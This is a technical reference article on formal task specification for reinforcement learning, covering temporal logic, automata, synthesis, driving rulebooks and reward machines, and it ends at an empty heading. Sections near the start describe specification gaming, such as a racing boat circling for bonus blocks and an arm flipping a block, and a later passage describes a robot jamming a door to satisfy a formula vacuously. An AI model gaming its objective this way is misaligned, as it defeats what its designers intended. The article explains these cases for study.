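# Formal task specification languages for reinforcement learning

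## Stating a task as a condition on histories

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. After each step it receives a number, the reward, computed by a rule that a designer wrote, and it searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Formal task specification languages let the designer state the task another way, as an expression with an exact meaning, such as a temporal logic formula or a small automaton. A program then turns that expression into something the agent can learn from. The approach borrows heavily from program verification, where engineers have long needed to state precisely what a system should do over time.

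The usual model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. This distribution depends only on the current state and action; how the agent got there makes no difference. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, in the simplest case a probability distribution over actions for each state. When action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the agent receives the reward r(s, a, s′). Its discounted return is the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

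G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about a third as much. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, and the agent has to find one without knowing the transition probabilities in advance.

### How a reward goes wrong

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a grid in which the agent moves in four directions, picks up coffee by stepping onto the coffee machine's cell, delivers it by stepping onto the office's cell, and breaks any decoration it steps on. Suppose a designer wants coffee in the office and gives a reward of 1 for each pickup and 1 for each delivery. Let γ be 0.9, let the office be four steps from the machine, and let the agent start at the machine with a cup in hand. If it carries cups back and forth, it receives 1 every four steps, and its return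 is 0.9³ + 0.9⁷ + … ≈ 2.1. If it keeps stepping off the machine and straight back on, it receives 1 every two steps, and its return is 0.9 + 0.9³ + … ≈ 4.7. The optimal policy therefore collects coffee forever and never visits the office.

The designer can fix this by raising the reward for a delivery. In this layout, anything above roughly 3 is enough, but if the office were ten steps away, it would have to exceed 10. The reward needed therefore depends on the floor plan, which the designer may not know.

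Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the stated objective but not what its author intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind had collected around 60 examples by the time they wrote *Specification gaming* (2020). In one, a boat-racing agent received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks instead of finishing the race. The coffee agent makes the same mistake on a smaller scale. In another example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block over. Krakovna and colleagues locate the fault in how the task is stated, not in the learning algorithm. They add that a stronger algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so mistakes in stating the task can matter more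 as agents improve.

Sometimes no penalty makes the agent prefer the right action. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example, an MDP with a single decision in which the agent should reach a goal without ever entering a bad state. Action a₁ always fails because it leads through one bad state before reaching the goal. Action a₂ is better. It avoids bad states and reaches the goal with probability 1 − p, and traps the agent in a bad state forever with probability p. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty r for every step in a bad state, with γ = 0.8. A single bad step costs r, while an endless stay costs r(1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 5r. The agent prefers a₂ only if r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p. With p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 is enough. With p = 0.3, the left side is negative for every positive r, and raising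 the penalty only makes the wrong action more attractive. The only remaining option is to reward the agent for being in bad states, which can cause other problems.

Littman and colleagues concede that the example is contrived, but they report the same effect in larger and more natural environments. The effect arises in general because a discounted reward on states adds up visits, whereas the designer cares whether any visit occurs in the whole run. One bit of memory removes the problem, because the designer can then penalize the first bad state and ignore later ones.

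The coffee task needs memory too. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives an example in which the agent starts in cell ⟨4,6⟩, steps left to the machine at ⟨3,6⟩, steps back, and walks down two cells to the office at ⟨4,4⟩. The last move earns a reward of 1. An agent that walks straight down from ⟨4,6⟩ makes the same last move but should earn nothing. The reward is therefore non-Markovian, because it depends on the agent's history and not just its position. A designer could add a "has coffee" flag to the state by hand. With a specification language, the memory a task needs follows systematically from the statement of the task.

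### Labels and traces

The basic symbols of a specification language are atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about the current moment. The office task uses three: c (the agent is at the coffee machine), o (it is at the office) and d (it is on a decoration). A labelling function L determines which propositions are true at each step. In its simplest form, L maps each state to a set of propositions, but Toro Icarte and colleagues let it depend on the whole transition (s, a, s′). Each cell in the office task has at most one label, so the possible sets are {}, {c}, {o} and {d}.

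L maps the agent's run to a trace, the sequence of sets of propositions true at each step. The successful walk above produces the trace {}, {c}, {}, {}, {o}, which contains no coordinates or actions.

A task then becomes a condition that each trace either meets or fails. Bansal's *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* defines a logical specification as a set of desirable label sequences, and the value of a policy as the probability that it generates a sequence in the set. This satisfaction probability replaces expected return. Bansal notes that a reward function refers to the states and actions of one MDP and has no meaning in another, whereas a logical specification refers only to propositions. The same coffee specification therefore applies to every floor plan, though somebody has to supply a correct labelling function for each one.

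### Linear temporal logic

The most common language for such conditions is linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. An LTL formula combines atomic propositions with the logical connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) and with four temporal operators. The formal semantics defines when a formula holds at position i of an infinite trace, counting positions from 0:

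| Formula | Holds at position i when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| c | c is in the label set at position i | The agent is at the coffee machine now. |
| X φ ("next") | φ holds at position i + 1 | X c: the agent is at the machine on the next step. |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ holds at some position k ≥ i | F o: the agent reaches the office sooner or later. |
| G φ ("always") | φ holds at every position k ≥ i | G ¬d: the agent never steps on a decoration. |
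| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ holds at some k ≥ i, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including k | ¬o U c: the agent reaches the machine, and does not enter the office before that. |

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at position 0. F and G are both defined in terms of "until", with F φ as shorthand for "true U φ" and G φ for ¬F¬φ. The second argument of "until" must hold at some point, so an agent that stays away from the office forever without fetching coffee violates ¬o U c. The first argument need not hold when the second does.

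Short formulas cover many standard problems. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives formulas for three classic control benchmarks. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, driving an underpowered car up a hill is F goal, and swinging up a pendulum and keeping it there is F G up. Littman and colleagues express a taxi ride as F(fetched ∧ F delivered), where both propositions refer to the passenger. Their one-decision MDP becomes ¬b U g, with b for "bad state" and g for "goal". Action a₁ satisfies that formula with probability 0 and a₂ with probability 1 − p, so a₂ is the better action for every p below 1.

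The running example of this reference is the task "fetch coffee, then reach the office, never stepping on a decoration":

¬d U (c ∧ (¬d U o))

The formula requires the agent to avoid decorations until some moment when it is at the coffee machine, and from then on to avoid them until it is at the office. Since no cell carries two labels, this office visit must come strictly after the coffee. The "never" in the English sentence applies only up to the delivery, so the agent can break decorations afterwards and still satisfy the formula. A designer who wants to rule that out can add ∧ G ¬d. Mismatches like this between a sentence and its formula are a frequent source of error.

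Three traces show the formula at work. Each continues with empty sets forever.

- {}, {c}, {}, {}, {o} satisfies the formula. Coffee comes at position 1 and the office at position 4, with no decoration before it.
- {}, {c}, {d}, {o} violates it. The only coffee comes at position 1, and a decoration lies between it and the office.
- {}, {o}, {c}, {} violates it as well. The agent passed the office before it had coffee and never came back.

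An automaton, which is a finite set of memory states with rules for moving between them, can do the same checking one label at a time. This one has four states: "no coffee", where it starts, "has coffee", "delivered" and "failed". In "no coffee", the label c moves it to "has coffee", d moves it to "failed", and o or an empty set leaves it there. In "has coffee", o moves it to "delivered", d moves it to "failed", and c or an empty set leaves it there. It never leaves "delivered" or "failed". It accepts a trace if it reaches "delivered".

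On the first trace the automaton passes through "no coffee", "has coffee" (for three steps) and "delivered". On the second it ends in "failed", and the office label at the end comes too late to change that. On the third it stays in "has coffee" forever. A second cup doesn't change the automaton's state, so the agent that keeps collecting coffee makes no progress.

The automaton also shows how much an agent has to remember. In a corridor with the coffee machine at the left end and the office at the right, an agent in the middle cell should go left if it has no coffee and right if it does. No policy based on position alone can do this. Yang and colleagues point out more generally that an optimal policy for an LTL objective may have to depend on the whole history. For the coffee task, two memory states, "no coffee" and "has coffee", are enough.

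Researchers still use this environment as a test. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) uses a series of tasks on several maps, one of them 12 by 12 cells, and ends the episode when the agent steps on a decoration. Coffee delivery is the easiest task. In a harder one, the agent must patrol four locations in order, then collect mail and coffee in either order, and finally go to the office.

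### Traces that end

LTL describes infinite traces, but many tasks finish, and training usually proceeds in episodes of limited length. LTLf keeps the syntax of LTL and interprets it over finite traces. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo and Vardi, gives its semantics. "Eventually" means at some step up to and including the last, and "always" means at every step until the end. The coffee formula keeps its meaning, and a run that fetches coffee and then wanders until time runs out violates it.

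"Next" needs more care because the last step has no successor. In LTLf, X φ holds at a position only if there is a next position and φ holds there, so at the last step X φ is false for every φ, even "true". This operator is called strong next. It can be used to refer to the end of a history, since the formula ¬X true, abbreviated *last*, holds at the final step and no other. Its counterpart, weak next, is true at the last step by definition.

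The choice between strong next (X) and weak next can change whether a finite trace satisfies a formula. For example, the rule "after each coffee pickup, the next cell is not a decoration" can be written G(c → X ¬d), where → means "implies". The trace {}, {c} violates this formula even though the agent never enters a decoration cell, because X requires a next step and the pickup happens on the last one. If weak next replaces X, the trace satisfies the formula.

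Nested operators change meaning more drastically on finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F p, "always eventually p", means that p happens infinitely often. On a finite trace, it means that at every step, p holds then or later. Since nothing follows the last step, p must hold there, and if it does, the formula is true at every step. De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that on finite traces G F p is equivalent to "p holds at the last step", and so is F G p, "eventually always p". If an engineer writes G F c for an agent that should keep returning to the coffee machine, and then evaluates the formula on episodes of 100 steps, it requires only that the agent be at the machine at step 100.

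Some formulas can be satisfied on infinite traces but not on finite ones. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, give an example that translates directly to the office: F c ∧ G(c → F o) ∧ G(o → F c) ∧ G(¬c ∨ ¬o). The agent must fetch coffee at least once, every coffee must be followed by an office visit, every office visit must be followed by another coffee, and the two must never coincide. An agent that alternates between them forever satisfies the formula, but no finite trace does, because whichever event comes last is not followed by the other.

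The confusion between the two readings persists partly because it is often harmless. De Giacomo and colleagues checked whether each constraint in a standard library for business processes keeps its truth value when a finite trace is extended with an endlessly repeated "end" marker. All but one do. The exception contains a "next", and on finite traces it also forbids a certain task from coming last, which its informal description does not mention.

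### What a finite run can settle

An agent in training only produces finite runs, so it matters which formulas can be decided from a finite run. A prefix of a trace is good if every continuation satisfies the formula and bad if every continuation violates it. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) defines two classes of properties using these prefixes. In a safety property, every violating trace has a bad prefix. In a co-safety property, which others call a guarantee or reachability property, every satisfying trace has a good prefix. Recurrence ("infinitely often") and persistence ("from some point on, forever") fall outside both classes.

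| Class | Example | p holds at the end of | What a finite run can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, G p | G ¬d: never step on a decoration | every prefix | Violation only |
| Reachability, F p | F o: reach the office | some prefix | Satisfaction only |
| Recurrence, G F p | G F c: keep returning to the machine | infinitely many prefixes | Neither |
| Persistence, F G p | F G o: go to the office and stay there | all but finitely many prefixes | Neither |

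The third column of this table holds for a simple proposition p, and it generalises. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic called LTLf+, in which one specifies whether an LTLf formula should hold on some, all, infinitely many or all but finitely many prefixes of an infinite trace. Boolean combinations of such statements express everything that LTL can, and the paper gives a translation of any LTL formula into this form.

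Very few formulas are decidable in both directions, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether they are true or false. Two examples are X p and p ∧ X p ("p for two steps"). Yang and colleagues call such formulas finitary. None of their three control benchmarks is finitary. For example, a pole that has stayed up for an hour may still fall, and a car that has not reached the hilltop may still reach it.

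The coffee formula is a reachability property, and every successful run has a good prefix that ends when the coffee is delivered. If the agent breaks a decoration before then, an observer can tell immediately that the run has failed. An agent that wanders forever without delivering the coffee also violates the formula, but an observer cannot establish this at any step.

Some ordinary requirements cannot be confirmed or refuted by any finite observation. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) discusses "every request is eventually acknowledged", G(r → F a). After any finite history, an endless series of unanswered requests would violate the formula and an endless series of acknowledgements would satisfy it, so a monitor that waits for certainty never returns a verdict. It can return one if the designer adds a deadline or evaluates the formula with LTLf at the end of each episode. Either change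 alters the requirement, so the designer has to decide whether the new one is still right for the task.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) outlines the sequence that most methods follow to learn a policy from a formula. A translation program first turns the formula into an automaton. The method then combines the automaton with the environment into a product MDP, whose states record both the agent's position and its progress on the task. With four automaton states, a 12-by-12 office yields at most 576 product states. Next, the method assigns rewards in the product MDP, for example 1 on entering "delivered" and 0 everywhere else, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm searches for a policy that maximises them. Because the product state includes the automaton's memory, a policy that looks only at the current product state can still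 turn left without coffee and right with it. Bansal notes that a reward given only on full success is so sparse that learning goes badly, so most methods add intermediate rewards to guide the search.

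## Planning and synthesis when the environment is known

Engineers used temporal logic to check programs long before anyone trained an agent with it. When Pnueli (1977) wrote *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, a program usually counted as correct if it stopped with the right answer for its input. This definition does not cover an operating system, which should never stop. Pnueli used two notions to describe correctness for both programs that stop and programs that run forever. An invariance holds throughout every execution, for example "two processes never enter their critical sections together". An eventuality links two events in time, for example "whenever a program requests a resource, the system eventually grants it". His definition of a system requires only that it change state in discrete steps, and his examples include programs that drive robots.

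### From checking programs to constructing them

Synthesis constructs a program from a formula, whereas verification checks that every execution of a finished program satisfies one. Two early attempts at synthesis from temporal logic looked for a single execution that satisfies the formula. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011) point out in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* that this ignores the environment, which controls part of every execution.

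Suppose that at each step the environment decides whether to send a request r, and the system decides whether to issue a grant g. Many traces satisfy G(g ↔ X r), which requires a grant exactly when a request arrives at the next step, but no system can guarantee it because the system must decide whether to grant before it sees the request. In the slides *Synthesis of Designs*, Pnueli (2006) calls a specification that requires such knowledge of future inputs unrealizable, and distinguishes it from an inconsistent one such as g ∧ ¬g, which no trace satisfies.

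*On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) treats synthesis as a game between a system and its environment. At each step the environment chooses its propositions, then the system chooses its own. The system wins if the resulting infinite trace satisfies the formula. The synthesized program is a winning strategy, a rule for responding that wins whatever the environment does.

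Their method first translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite trace if it can visit an accepting state infinitely often. This automaton may be nondeterministic, meaning that the same label can allow several transitions, and it accepts if at least one sequence of transitions meets the condition. A player cannot follow such an automaton, because the right transition may depend on labels that the environment has yet to choose, so the method converts it into a deterministic one. Each of the two translations can increase the size exponentially, so in the worst case the final automaton is doubly exponential in the length n of the formula. As a rough guide, 2^(2^n) is 65,536 for n = 4 and more than four billion for n = 5. Bloem and colleagues report that this result discouraged many practitioners from trying synthesis.

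Their own remedy is to restrict the formulas. General Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), covers specifications of the form

(G F p₁ ∧ … ∧ G F pₘ) → (G F q₁ ∧ … ∧ G F qₙ)

The p's are assumptions about the environment and the q's are guarantees by the system. An office robot's specification might be (G F open) → (G F c ∧ G F o): if the office door opens again and again, the robot keeps visiting both the coffee machine and the office. For a design with m assumptions, n guarantees and N states, synthesis takes on the order of mnN² symbolic steps, each of which computes all the predecessors of a set of states at once. With two assumptions, three guarantees and 576 states, that is about two million steps, up to a constant factor. Synthesis takes less computation partly because the user supplies the parts of the specification as deterministic automata, which avoids a computationally demanding translation.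 However, GR(1) cannot express everything in LTL, and combining many small automata can still produce a very large state space. Bloem and colleagues synthesized a buffer from an IBM tutorial and an arbiter for an industrial hardware bus, whereas earlier work had handled only toy examples such as traffic lights.

Roboticists adopted the same form. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes how GR(1) methods put assumptions about the robot and its surroundings on the left side of the implication instead of modelling the system explicitly. But a robot that can jam the door shut can make the assumption false, and so satisfy the whole formula without delivering anything. This is vacuous satisfaction, in which an agent satisfies a clause only because the situation it governs never arises.

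### Temporal goals and history-dependent rewards

In artificial intelligence planning, a goal was long defined as a set of states in which the plan should end. In the 1990s Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza introduced temporally extended goals, which are temporal formulas over the whole sequence of states that a plan passes through. Their method, called progression, rewrites the formula after each step into the formula that the rest of the plan must satisfy.

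For the coffee task, the planner starts with ¬d U (c ∧ (¬d U o)). An empty label set leaves this formula unchanged. The label c reduces it to ¬d U o, which o then reduces to "true". A decoration turns either formula into "false". The four possible formulas correspond exactly to the automaton states "no coffee", "has coffee", "delivered" and "failed". Progression therefore builds the automaton as the planner needs it, and the planner can abandon a partial plan as soon as its formula becomes "false".

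Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove brought the idea to decision processes in 1996. They attached rewards to formulas about the past, such as "the agent is at the office now and was at the coffee machine earlier". In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) define such history-dependent rewards as functions of the sequence of states and actions so far. A table of these rewards would be impractically large, since four actions over 20 steps already give about a trillion action sequences. If a formula defines the reward, a planner can add a small amount of memory to the state to get an ordinary MDP with the same rewards. Reward machines are a later form of this idea.

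### Solving the product MDP

If every action has a single known outcome, planning for an LTL formula is a graph search. Tumova and colleagues pair each environment state with each state of a Büchi automaton and connect one pair to another when a single action moves both the environment and the automaton accordingly. They search for a lasso, a path from the start to a cycle that contains an accepting state. Repeating the cycle forever satisfies the formula, and if the graph has no lasso, no plan can satisfy the formula.

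In an MDP an action can have several outcomes, so the planner needs a policy instead of a path. It generally also needs a deterministic automaton. For example, a nondeterministic Büchi automaton for the formula F G o, "go to the office and stay there", accepts a trace by guessing the moment after which the agent never leaves, and a random slip can later make the guess wrong. No deterministic Büchi automaton can express this formula, so planners use a deterministic Rabin automaton. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs of state sets, and it accepts a trace if, for at least one pair, it visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. For F G o, it needs only two states, "away", which it must visit finitely often, and "at the office", which it must visit infinitely often.

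The agent also needs somewhere to spend the infinite remainder of its run. An end component is a set of product states, with a choice of allowed actions in each, that meets two conditions. No allowed action can take the agent out of the set, and allowed actions can take it from any state in the set to any other. Under every policy, the states that the agent visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. Conversely, an agent that picks randomly among the allowed actions will visit every state in the component infinitely often. An end component is accepting if doing so meets the automaton's acceptance condition. The planner can therefore proceed as follows:

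1. Translate the formula into a deterministic automaton.
2. Construct the product MDP. Under action a, the probability of moving from (s, q) to (s′, q′) is P(s′ | s, a) if the label of s′ takes the automaton from q to q′, and 0 otherwise.
3. Find the accepting end components.
4. Compute the highest probability v of reaching one. Inside an accepting component v is 1, and elsewhere v(s, q) is the maximum over actions of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′, q′).

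A six-cell office is enough to show the whole calculation:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | coffee machine | empty | office |
| Bottom | empty | decoration | empty |

A move succeeds with probability 0.9. Otherwise the agent slips one cell down, or stays put if it is already in the bottom row. It starts in the top middle cell without coffee. Six cells and four automaton states give 24 product states, of which the agent can reach 18. Six of these are "delivered" states. The automaton never leaves "delivered", and the agent can move among all six cells, so together they form an accepting end component. Another six are "failed" states, where v is 0. Six states remain:

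| Cell | Memory | Best move | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top middle | has coffee | right | 0.9 |
| Machine | has coffee | right | 0.9 |
| Bottom left | has coffee | up | 0.9 |
| Top middle | no coffee | left | 0.81 |
| Office | no coffee | left | 0.81 |
| Bottom right | no coffee | up | 0.81 |

When the agent is in the top middle cell with coffee, it moves right and succeeds with probability 0.9, because a slip lands it on the decoration. At the machine, a slip only takes it to the corner below, and it can return and try again. Its probability of success from the machine, v, therefore satisfies v = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1v, which gives v = 0.9. Without coffee, the agent has to leave the middle cell twice, so its probability of success from there is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

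The equations in step 4 have more than one solution. An agent with coffee can move between the machine and the corner below it forever at no risk, so the equations would also hold if both states had the value 1, since each state could take its value from the other. The planner avoids this wrong solution by starting every v outside the accepting component at 0 and repeating the update, which converges to the smallest solution.

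Reactive synthesis treats the agent's slips in the same office as if an opponent chose them. The opponent could wait until the agent reached the middle cell and then push it onto the decoration, so the agent has no winning strategy, although it succeeds 81% of the time when the slips are random.

Suppose the agent should deliver coffee forever without breaking a decoration, written G F c ∧ G F o ∧ G ¬d. Without slips, the top row would contain an accepting end component and the agent would succeed with probability 1. But each crossing of the middle cell carries a 10% risk of failure, and the task requires infinitely many crossings, so no accepting end component exists and every policy has satisfaction probability 0. A planner that maximises this probability therefore ranks a policy that delivers many cups before its first accident no higher than one that walks straight into the decoration.

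### Goals that cannot all be met

When no strategy satisfies a specification, an engineer can revise it, add assumptions about the environment or, as Tumova and colleagues mention, give the robot new skills. The engineer can also look for the behaviour that violates the specification least. In the earlier *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) give each LTL formula a reward and search a deterministic model for the trace with the highest total reward from the formulas it satisfies. One of their examples is a car that leaves its lane to pass a parked car. With 20 formulas, trying every subset would require solving up to a million planning problems, but their algorithm solves only one.

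Under this scheme a formula earns its whole reward or nothing, so a car loses as much for one second outside its lane as for a hundred. Rewards also add up, so if the most important formula is worth 10 and three minor ones are worth 4 each, a planner that must choose between them will satisfy the three minor ones. For yes-or-no goals, a designer can prevent this by making each reward larger than the sum of all the lower ones, as in 8, 4, 2, 1. With 19 goals in strict order, this doubling pattern requires a top reward of 262,144.

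Other planners measure how badly a run breaks each rule. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) does this with a weighted automaton built from a set of prioritised safety rules. An example in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) has four such rules for a car: avoid collisions, stay on the road, keep clear of other vehicles and stay in the correct lane.

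When violations have sizes, a weighted sum and a lexicographic ranking can lead to different plans. Suppose a planner adds a penalty of 100 for a collision and 1 for each second outside the lane, and an obstruction forces the car to either collide or spend 101 seconds outside its lane. The weighted sum is 100 for the collision and 101 for the detour, so the planner chooses the collision. If the collision penalty is raised to 1,000, the planner still chooses the collision when the detour takes 1,001 seconds. A lexicographic ranking compares plans by collisions first and by time outside the lane only to break ties, so the planner chooses the detour however long it takes.

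If every trip lasts at most an hour, a collision weight of 3,601 reproduces the ranking. This stops working when the top-ranked cost is continuous. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost pairs [3.005, 100] and [3.006, 2], with the more important cost first. The first pair ranks higher, but a weighted sum agrees only if the weight on the first cost exceeds 98,000. A smaller gap between the first costs would require a larger weight.

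In general, no real-valued function h can represent a lexicographic order over two continuous costs. If one did, the numbers between h(x, 0) and h(x, 1) would form an interval for each value x of the higher-priority cost, and the intervals for different x could not overlap. Each interval would then contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are uncountably many values of x and only countably many rationals.

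The same pair of costs also shows a weakness of strict rankings, because a negligible difference of 0.001 in one cost outweighs a difference of 98 in the other. Halder and colleagues therefore sort each cost into bands. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h can count as the same violation, while 10 km/h falls into a worse band. With finitely many bands, a single number can represent the ranking again. Their example ranks collisions first, progress second and lane-keeping third. A car that passes a broken-down vehicle and returns to its lane has the banded costs [0, 1, 1], one that stays behind it has [0, 5, 0], and one that collides has [1, 4, 0]. Multiplying the three costs by 32, 4 and 1 and adding the results gives 5, 20 and 48, in the right order. However, two trajectories in the same band tie on that rule even if one is slightly worse, and a lower-ranked rule can then reverse their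 order.

### Rulebooks

A total ranking forces the designer to order every pair of rules. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) relax this requirement with a method they developed for self-driving cars at nuTonomy. A rule is a function that gives each outcome a violation score of zero or more. For a speed limit, the score can be the time spent above the limit, possibly multiplied by the excess speed. For harm to people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car will at least slow down when it cannot avoid a collision.

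A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order that may be partial. One rule can outrank another, two rules can have equal rank, or the designer can leave them incomparable. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives property safety and animal safety as an example of incomparable rules. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less than y does. When the priorities form a total order, this comparison is lexicographic. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats ordinary weighted sums as the opposite case, in which all rules have equal rank.

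An example from Censi and colleagues has four trajectories past a stationary obstacle:

| Trajectory | Blocked by obstacle | Crosses lane boundary | Passes too close | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | second |
| c | no | yes | no | third |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

Avoiding blockage ranks highest and path length lowest. Lane-keeping and clearance rank between them and are incomparable with each other. Trajectory b is better than a because a is blocked, which matters more than b's greater length. Trajectory c is better than d because it is shorter. But b and c are incomparable, because each violates a rule that the other satisfies and no higher-ranked rule separates them. If a manufacturer later ranks lane-keeping above clearance, b becomes better than c, and the opposite ranking makes c better. Either addition preserves every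 preference the original rulebook established.

These comparisons apply to known outcomes, but a planner has to choose before it knows what other road users will do. Its choice may also influence them, as when a slowing car encourages a pedestrian to cross. Wongpiromsarn therefore scores each trajectory on each rule by a measure of risk, such as the expected violation or the average of the worst cases, and counts only the risk above a threshold. Trajectories below the threshold tie on that rule, so lower-ranked rules can decide between them.

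### Choosing the ranking

A ranking of rules can settle questions that an engineer may have no authority to settle. Censi and colleagues tested a planner in which two vehicles suddenly appear 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, both driving slowly towards it. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s and can brake at 3.5 m/s², so it needs almost 13 metres to stop and could not stop in time even if the other vehicles stood still. If one rule covers all collisions, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path lets it brake more. If avoiding collisions for which it is at fault ranks above avoiding those that others cause, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle coming the wrong way. Censi and colleagues argue that national regulation should set priorities concerning safety and liability after public discussion. They put human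 safety at the top and regard the order of the other groups of rules as open. Their production code had about 15 rules, and they estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, collected 19 driving rules, which allow more than 10³⁵ priority orders. To narrow the choice, they sort the rules into groups, such as safety-critical rules and passenger comfort, and rank the groups. In a test on 92 scenarios, their default ranking agreed with the majority human preference between pairs of trajectories 80.9% of the time. The median annotator agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, so most of the disagreement may reflect differences between people. The dataset did not allow a test of the rules on progress and comfort, however, so the result is little evidence of how people weigh safety against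 speed.

Choosing a separate ranking for each scenario raised agreement to about 86%. Chang and colleagues searched for the order that best fitted each scenario's own preferences, so this figure is closer to an upper bound than to a prediction for new situations. The search also showed that a fixed order fails when pedestrians walk close to the car, where the default ranking favoured evasive manoeuvres to gain clearance but most people wanted the car to hold its course. The wording of a rule also matters. Checking whether the car's centre, instead of its whole body, is on the correct side of the road changed 69 of the ranking's results.

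Even when the ranking of rules is agreed, enforcing it may be too slow, because a planner that optimises one rule at a time, holding the higher-ranked results fixed, has to solve several problems at every step. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) replan ten times a second, solving a single problem each time with four widely separated weights for safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. They acknowledge that a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one. In 150 recorded traffic scenarios, their controller followed safety and traffic rules about as well as the human drivers on average. Its compliance was 2 to 3 percentage points lower on three rules, including the speed limit, mainly in scenarios where its path differed most from the human driver's.

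### Without the transition probabilities

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can still track its product state, because updating the automaton requires only the current label, but it can no longer compute the end components. In the six-cell office, endless delivery succeeds with probability 1 if the agent never slips and with probability 0 if it slips once in a thousand moves. An agent that slips this rarely would still complete 1,000 crossings without an accident 37% of the time, and no finite number of clean crossings can rule out such slips. The probability of completing a single delivery is less sensitive to small changes in the chance of slipping. If that chance is 0.11 instead of 0.1, the probability of success falls only from 0.81 to 0.79.

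Strict rankings also work poorly with costs estimated from random samples, because a lower rule counts only when the higher ones tie. Two such estimates almost never tie exactly, so noise in the top-ranked cost would decide most comparisons unless the designer adds bands or thresholds. Learning methods assign rewards in the product MDP instead of searching for accepting end components, in the hope that the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability.

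## Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads labels and outputs a reward on each transition. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. They observed that an agent usually treats its reward function as a black box, even though somebody had to program it. An agent that can see the stages of its task can use them to learn faster.

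### The definition

In the later journal version by Toro Icarte and colleagues, a reward machine over a set of propositions P has five parts:

- a finite set of states U;
- an initial state u₀ in U;
- a set F of terminal states, none of them in U;
- a transition function δᵤ, which takes a state in U and a set of true propositions and returns the next state;
- a reward function δᵣ, which assigns to each state in U an ordinary reward function r(s, a, s′).

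In a simple reward machine, the reward depends only on the machine's state and the current label set, which is enough for the coffee task. U contains the initial state "no coffee" and the state "has coffee", and F contains "delivered" and "failed". The machine has the same transitions as the four-state automaton for the coffee formula. It gives a reward of 1 when it reads o in "has coffee" and 0 on every other transition.

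The general form also covers rewards that depend on the agent's exact movements. In one experiment by Toro Icarte and colleagues, a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah runs back and forth between two points. The reward machine gives a reward of 1,000 for each lap and subtracts a small penalty for the force applied to the joints. It has no terminal states, so the task never ends by itself. Any ordinary reward function is a reward machine with one state, so a designer can also write a bad reward as a reward machine. They acknowledge that the format does not generally stop an agent from finding unintended ways to collect reward.

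Adding the machine's state u to the agent's state s makes the coffee reward Markovian. When action a takes the agent from s to s′, the label L(s, a, s′) and the state u determine the next machine state and the reward, so the earlier history doesn't matter. This produces a product MDP like the one built from an automaton, and any reinforcement-learning algorithm keeps its usual guarantees on it. This requires correct labels and a task that needs only finite memory, although later work has added stacks and counters to reward machines.

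### Compiling a formula into a machine

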